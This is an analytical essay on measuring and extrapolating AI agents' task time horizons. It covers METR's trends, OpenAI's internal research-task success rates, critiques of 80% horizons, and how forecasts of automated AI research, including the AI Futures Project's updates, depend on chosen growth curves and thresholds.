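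Neither task gives a time horizon or a growth rate, since measuring a time horizon would require tasks of different lengths. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar weakness in judgment. Some told the company that its agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people have to check closely, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Those who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra said all of its central ideas came from people.

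Pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute to judgment in at least one area.

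### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's November report covers work that its researchers gave to agents. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without help doubled for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled for those that would take four to eight. Both the success rates and the task lengths are OpenAI's estimates. Unlike METR's fixed set of tasks, OpenAI's set depends on what its researchers chose to delegate each month.

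Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two more that *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports from the same study.

| Kind of work | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
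| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories show the same pattern. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate could raise the overall success rate by itself. Suppose agents did only two tasks, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for running models (25%). If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the work, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the gain. This is plausible because agents worked 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May, and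 people probably didn't hand over 11 times as much of exactly the same work. If the new work was harder, however, the gain could understate how much the agents improved.

Successes that needed human help aren't comparable to those in the November figures, which describe agents working on their own. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

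OpenAI's claim to have an "automated research intern" is easy to misread for the same reason. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Extending the October results with METR's curve suggests that an agent would complete a task of 24 working hours unaided about 17% of the time.

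### Naam's comparison with benchmark projections

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data show how badly benchmarks mislead. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and, using a similar Google DeepMind chart that covers a single period, Google's at about nine minutes. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, which implies about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

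Naam derived the 8.8 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement. About five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year, and OpenAI puts its own models' growth since August 2025 at 16.4, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. By Naam's rule, those rates mean 2.8 to 3.3 doublings a year, or 7x to 10x growth. His comparison therefore tests a trend close to the tenfold one. Even the 4 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

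Some of the gap probably exists because the figures describe different people's time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a handful of repairs. If OpenAI estimated lengths for researchers who know its code, 16 minutes of their time would be 80 minutes to 4.8 hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold, which would leave about a threefold gap.

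Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more important, because a constant difference in reference groups can't explain a growing gap. He bases it on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. That growth also fell far short of the AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania cites Naam's chart against a critic who had used METR's horizons and similar trends to argue that very powerful AI is close.

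### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. If METR's curve applies with a slope of 0.6, dividing the change in a success rate's log-odds by 0.6 gives the number of times the horizon doubled.

For tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23% to 46%, which raised the log-odds by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. At 0.6 per doubling, that is 1.7 doublings in seven months. For tasks of four to eight hours, the log-odds rose from −1.90 to −0.62, or 2.1 doublings. These rates equal growth of 8x and 13x a year, on either side of tenfold. By this calculation, OpenAI's horizon is much shorter than the benchmarks suggest, but the gap isn't clearly widening.

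The check assumes that researchers delegated similar work in both months, that OpenAI estimated task lengths consistently and that the slope didn't change. Even if the slope stayed constant, its value matters a lot.

| Constant slope | Growth per year, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Growth per year, tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 15x | 27x |
| 0.6 | 8x | 13x |
| 0.69 | 6x | 9x |

The highest and lowest slopes come from fitting OpenAI's October and March data separately. If the slope really fell from 0.69 to 0.46 over those months, growth depends on the success level. It would be about 5x a year at 50% success and only 1.5x at 80%, as the earlier fit to these data showed. The same two curves give about 18x a year at 20% success, where task length rises from 3.4 hours to 18. A flatter curve means that agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones, so Naam's 80% horizon captures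 the part of the curve that moved least.

In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. If the mix of work was similar, the length of task they complete 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months. That is growth of at least 3.3x a year, and this estimate doesn't depend on the curve. Any more precise growth rate, including Naam's at 80%, relies on extending a curve beyond the data, because OpenAI's March success rates (13% to 23%) don't overlap with its October rates (35% to 46%).

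### Why 80% success can tell a different story

A few tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length can drastically shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that, on tasks that can be completed, a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6, which gives it an 80% horizon of about two hours. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken, it has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then drops to about 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops much less, to 6.6 hours. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all.

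Test designers remove faulty tasks when they find them, as METR did when it revised its collection, while researchers at work delegate whatever comes up. An 80% horizon can therefore be far shorter at work than on a benchmark, even if the model is equally good at sound tasks in both. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools is meant to account for this, so his result depends on how many such tasks he assumes.

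Failures of this kind can also make growth look slow. OpenAI's four success rates fit a curve with a constant slope of 0.8 if 38% of tasks fail whatever their length. On the remaining tasks, the 50% horizon would have grown from 1.8 hours in March to 7.1 hours in October, or about 11x a year. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same data flattens over time because success on the shorter tasks is approaching the 62% ceiling, and the curve's 80% horizon barely moves.

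This version fits no better than one in which the slope fell, since each uses four adjustable numbers to fit four success rates. A single ceiling for all work is also too simple, because agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks. The 38% would include both impossible tasks and work that agents can't yet do, so users can't ignore it. But the two versions have very different implications for growth, and success rates for short tasks would help tell them apart. If agents failed more than a third of ten-minute tasks of the same kinds, a ceiling would be the better explanation.

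A short 80% horizon matters less when a person can check the work quickly. If an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, delegating it saves 83 minutes on average, before counting the time to write instructions and check the result. If that takes 20 minutes, a researcher gains about an hour per task, but if it takes 90 minutes, she loses seven minutes. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail at more than half of such tasks. In an internal poll that Infobae reports, 27 of 28 preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

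Checking is likely to take longest on open-ended work, where a poor result can look finished. It also tends to take longer as tasks get longer. Longer tasks are harder to test realistically, too. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years of work, and expects such tests to become exponentially harder to build while their validity declines.

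## Extrapolating the trend as a forecast

If task length grows tenfold a year and AI models can do a week of a person's work today, models two years from now will be able to do about two years of a person's work. Forecasts of automated AI research or general intelligence often start from this arithmetic, but they also rely on two assumptions it doesn't establish. One is that a model with a long horizon on METR's tasks can carry out equally long projects at a real company. The other is that some particular horizon, such as a month or a year, is enough for AI to do research without people.

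### What each step requires

The trend on the kind of tasks METR uses will continue only if its causes do, and reinforcement learning, probably one of the main causes, may have little room left to expand. Researchers can at least check whether it does continue as new models come out, provided they keep adding longer tasks with reliable estimates of how long they take humans.

To move from test tasks to real projects, models must cope with unclear goals, other people and results that no program can check. When METR first published the trend, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it noted that models couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their rapid improvement related to real-world impact. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly argues that Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour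 horizon in software doesn't mean it can do most things people can do in 16 hours. He doubts that it could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot.

Predicting automated research from models' ability to complete long projects assumes that task length is what holds models back. A model could complete year-long projects that people define for it and still be bad at choosing which projects are worth doing. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about when AI could replace most remote workers, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

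The probabilities of the argument's steps multiply. Someone who is 80% sure that the trend will hold, 50% sure that it would then carry over to real projects, and 50% sure that such projects would be enough for automated research should give the whole argument a probability of 20%. Automated research could also arrive by another route, so its overall probability could be higher.

### A two-year projection

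*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Suppose this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release the model. If the horizon grows by a factor of g each year, it is 40 × gᵗ hours after t years, and it reaches H hours after ln(H/40) / ln(g) years. A working year is 2,000 hours.

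| Growth factor per year | Horizon in September 2028 | Date the horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x (7-month doubling) | 2.6 working months | December 2029 |
| 7x | 1 working year | September 2028 |
| 10x | 2 working years | May 2028 |
| 17x | 5.8 working years | January 2028 |

METR's 7x and 17x annual growth rates come from fits that start in 2023 and 2024. Extrapolated for two years, they give horizons that differ by a factor of (17/7)², or about 5.9, but the dates on which they reach one working year are less than eight months apart. A forecast of when the horizon will reach a given length therefore looks more certain than a forecast of its length on a given date, even when both come from the same curve.

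An error in today's measured horizon has a limited effect on the forecast. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At tenfold growth a year, that moves a predicted date by 12 × log₁₀(2.3), or about four months, however far away the target is. An error in the growth rate matters more the further away the target is. For a target of ten working years, the gap between the dates predicted by 7x and 17x annual growth widens to a year.

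The success level and the type of task can matter much more. An 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so at the same growth rate it reaches one working year about eight months later, in January 2029. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks at 16 minutes in October 2026. Growing tenfold a year, that horizon would reach one working year in late summer 2030. At 1.5x a year, the slowest rate consistent with OpenAI's data, it would get there in 2048.

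### Three curves through the same points

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes q times as long as the one before it, and the next one takes d months, then n doublings take

d(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months.

Growth is slower than exponential if q is above 1 and faster if q is below 1. In the faster case, the total time for all future doublings cannot exceed d / (1 − q). For example, if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The table shows how much the horizon grows under each assumption.

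| Curve | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 8x | 41x | 155x |
| Constant doubling time | 10x | 100x | 1,000x |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 14x | 1,400x | Infinite |

After a year, the fastest curve is only 1.8 times as high as the slowest. METR's usual error for a single model is about a factor of two in each direction, and only a few models set a record each year, so a year of data can't reliably separate these curves. By the end of the following year, however, they differ 34-fold.

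A longer series is of limited help because the older points come from models trained without much reinforcement learning, so a sudden change in 2024 can look like a gradual bend. A straight line fits METR's combined TH1 and TH1.1 series slightly worse than it fits the original series, but either a sudden change or a gradual bend would produce this. Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's data and concluded that it can't distinguish between trajectories. Anthropic's capability index has a similar problem. METR fitted the index's recent points with a steeper slope, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope also matched them quite well.

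One noisy estimate for a recent model can make the growth rate appear to change or hide a real change. When the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above the trend, Lee wrote that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

Forecasters therefore have to choose a curve mostly on other grounds. The main argument for slower growth is that companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning much faster than training as a whole. The main argument for faster growth is that AI now helps to improve AI. Another is that a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes might do as well on a two-year project as on a one-year project. If its success rate never fell below 50% at any length, its 50% time horizon would be infinite even though its ability was finite. As models approached that point, each doubling would need a smaller improvement than the last.

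This also means that a bend in the curve may reflect the choice of unit more than a change in AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each additional unit means the same improvement. Progress can then be exponential on one measure and steady on another. For example, Anthropic's index rises in a straight line while time horizons double at regular intervals. Minutes are well defined and can still be extrapolated, but Lewis' objection undermines the inference from exponential growth in minutes to exponential growth in ability.

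### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021, Wei's PhD adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast how far AI would progress in mathematics by July 2025. When Wei announced the IMO result, he recalled that he had predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought other forecasters were too optimistic. Google's Minerva passed 50% in June 2022, three years before the forecast date, and o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024.

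The error is large when converted to time horizons. If MATH problems take one minute and METR's usual slope applies, a score of 30% corresponds to a horizon of about 23 seconds. In Wei's own sequence, the IMO gold medal put the horizon at about 100 minutes, or 270 times as long. Over four years, that means he underestimated yearly growth by a factor of four. This is only one person's forecast, though, and he brought it up because it was so wrong.

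METR's original trend also proved too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised the record to about 6 hours by September 2026, and doubling every four months to about 23. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is longer than either. Kwa and colleagues had suspected in their paper that growth was speeding up, so readers who took the seven-month trend as METR's whole forecast overlooked part of the evidence.

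Some forecasts overestimated progress instead. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024, compared with about 210 days historically. He concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

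Five months later, METR's fits to data from 2024 onward gave doubling times of 109 days on its old tasks and 89 days on its new ones, both shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures for those years. The later fits included more models, and the 89-day fit used a different set of tasks. Greenblatt's conclusion was reasonable in August 2025, but anyone who extrapolated from it would have greatly underestimated progress in 2026.

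METR's own staff came closer in an informal poll that one employee ran in late 2025, which asked about the longest 50% horizon METR would have reported by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Respondents put the chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure at only about 60%, mainly because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

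Interpolating between the two probabilities gives a median of about 22 hours. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the staff's median was too low by a factor of 1.8, or about three months of progress at tenfold growth a year. Their Brier scores (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome) were 0.10 on the first question and 0.50 on the second. The average of 0.30 is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both. Two closely related questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, and the second score depends on a second-hand figure for Astra.

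The slowdown predicted for 2026 has also not happened so far. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* projected that doubling times would return to seven months by the end of the year, as reinforcement learning ran out of room to expand. METR's reported doubling time in November was 3.6 months.

That figure alone is weak evidence against a slowdown, because a few slow months at the end would barely change a fit over several years. The level of the horizon is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours in November 2025. If the record had then doubled every seven months, it would have been about 13 hours by September 2026, and if it had doubled every 3.6 months, about 32 hours. A gradual slowdown would have put it between the two. Astra's 40 hours is above that range, and Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring. The slowdown could still come in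 2027, since its main cause, a limit on reinforcement learning, would take effect later if companies found ways to use reinforcement learning more efficiently.

Four of these five forecasts were too low, and the one that was too high covered only a few months. This suggests people have tended to underestimate growth over longer periods. But all four underestimates involve the same acceleration after 2024, so they don't justify adding a fixed correction to the next forecast.

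### Horizon thresholds in forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, has used horizons as thresholds most explicitly. It once called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin notes in his critique. Its model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", which the group defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

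To get a date from the model, the forecasters first choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need and estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) would produce it. They then estimate when a company will have that much compute. The date therefore depends directly on the horizon they choose.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one and moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the update's doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months, a threefold cut in the threshold brings the date forward by six or seven months, so it could account for almost half of the change.

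A threshold of one year is far longer than most programming tasks take. At METR's usual slope, an 80% horizon of one year means a 50% horizon of about five years. One reason to set the threshold so high is that an automated coder has to replace engineers in everything they do, including vaguely defined work that METR's tasks leave out. Requiring a long horizon on well-defined tasks provides a safety margin for that work. But nobody has measured how large the margin should be, and Kokotajlo's threefold revision suggests that the evidence constrains it only loosely.

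His date also depended on the choice of curve. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If horizons kept doubling every four months from there, they would not reach one working year until late 2029, so a median of mid-2028 requires the doubling time to shorten.

By August, the forecasters themselves saw "huge weaknesses" in this approach (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace an exponential as effective compute increases, and their answers lead to vastly different dates.

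They added two other ways to anchor the model, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift, and extrapolated the amount by which it exceeds 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess is 0.5. When the excess doubles, they work twice as fast as they would without AI, and when it doubles again, three times as fast. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the forecasters want to predict, but it is harder to measure, because most estimates come from asking engineers how much faster they think they are.

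### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the project moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now focuses on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

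Their largest reason was METR's report, from which they derived a speed-up from AI of about 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

None of the simple extrapolations in the update uses a required time horizon.

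| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift reported by researchers | Mid-2028 |
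| The project's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but they aren't independent. Several rely on Anthropic's data or on researchers' opinions of their own productivity, and a mistake about the past year would move most of them in the same direction.

February 2027 is the least convincing date. The forecasters obtained it by discarding every run of their model that didn't match METR's estimate, but such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model. The remaining runs rely on assumptions at the extremes of the model's range, and they may match for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

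In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra describes an even faster possibility, in which AI speeds up research and the resulting models speed it up further. Extrapolating this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive. It holds only if the gains from better AI keep outweighing the growing difficulty of further progress, and a single period of acceleration can't establish that they will.

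Both forecasts rely heavily on METR's redacted report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one skeptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

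The forecasters' own dates have also changed a lot. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In November 2026, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Small changes in an assumed growth rate move such dates by years, so a reader should expect more revisions of this size, even from careful, honest forecasters.

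### Objections to any threshold

In a rough test, one threshold already looks too high. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that models would have horizons of about six months in early 2028 and that this would probably be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research. METR found a speed-up of almost that size at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public model had a reported horizon of about a week. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or 25 times as long as a week of work. Anthropic's internal models may have had longer horizons than public ones, but probably not 25 times longer.

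AI seems to have sped up research while people still chose the projects, divided up the work and corrected mistakes. Under those conditions, completing many short tasks can be worth as much as completing a few long ones, so there is no single horizon at which AI begins to speed up research. Full automation is different because no people would divide up the work.

Even for full automation, the required task length is hard to specify. Marcus points out that a software engineer's job may involve overseeing projects that take months or years. He also considers 50% success far too low a standard. A standard of 80% or 95% would be stricter, but it wouldn't test whether a model would notice which of its results were wrong, as an automated researcher would need to.

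A threshold stated in hours also has to specify whose hours they are. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experts. If a forecaster sets the threshold at one year of an expert's time but measures horizons in contractors' time, the predicted date will be 8 to 15 months too early at tenfold growth a year.
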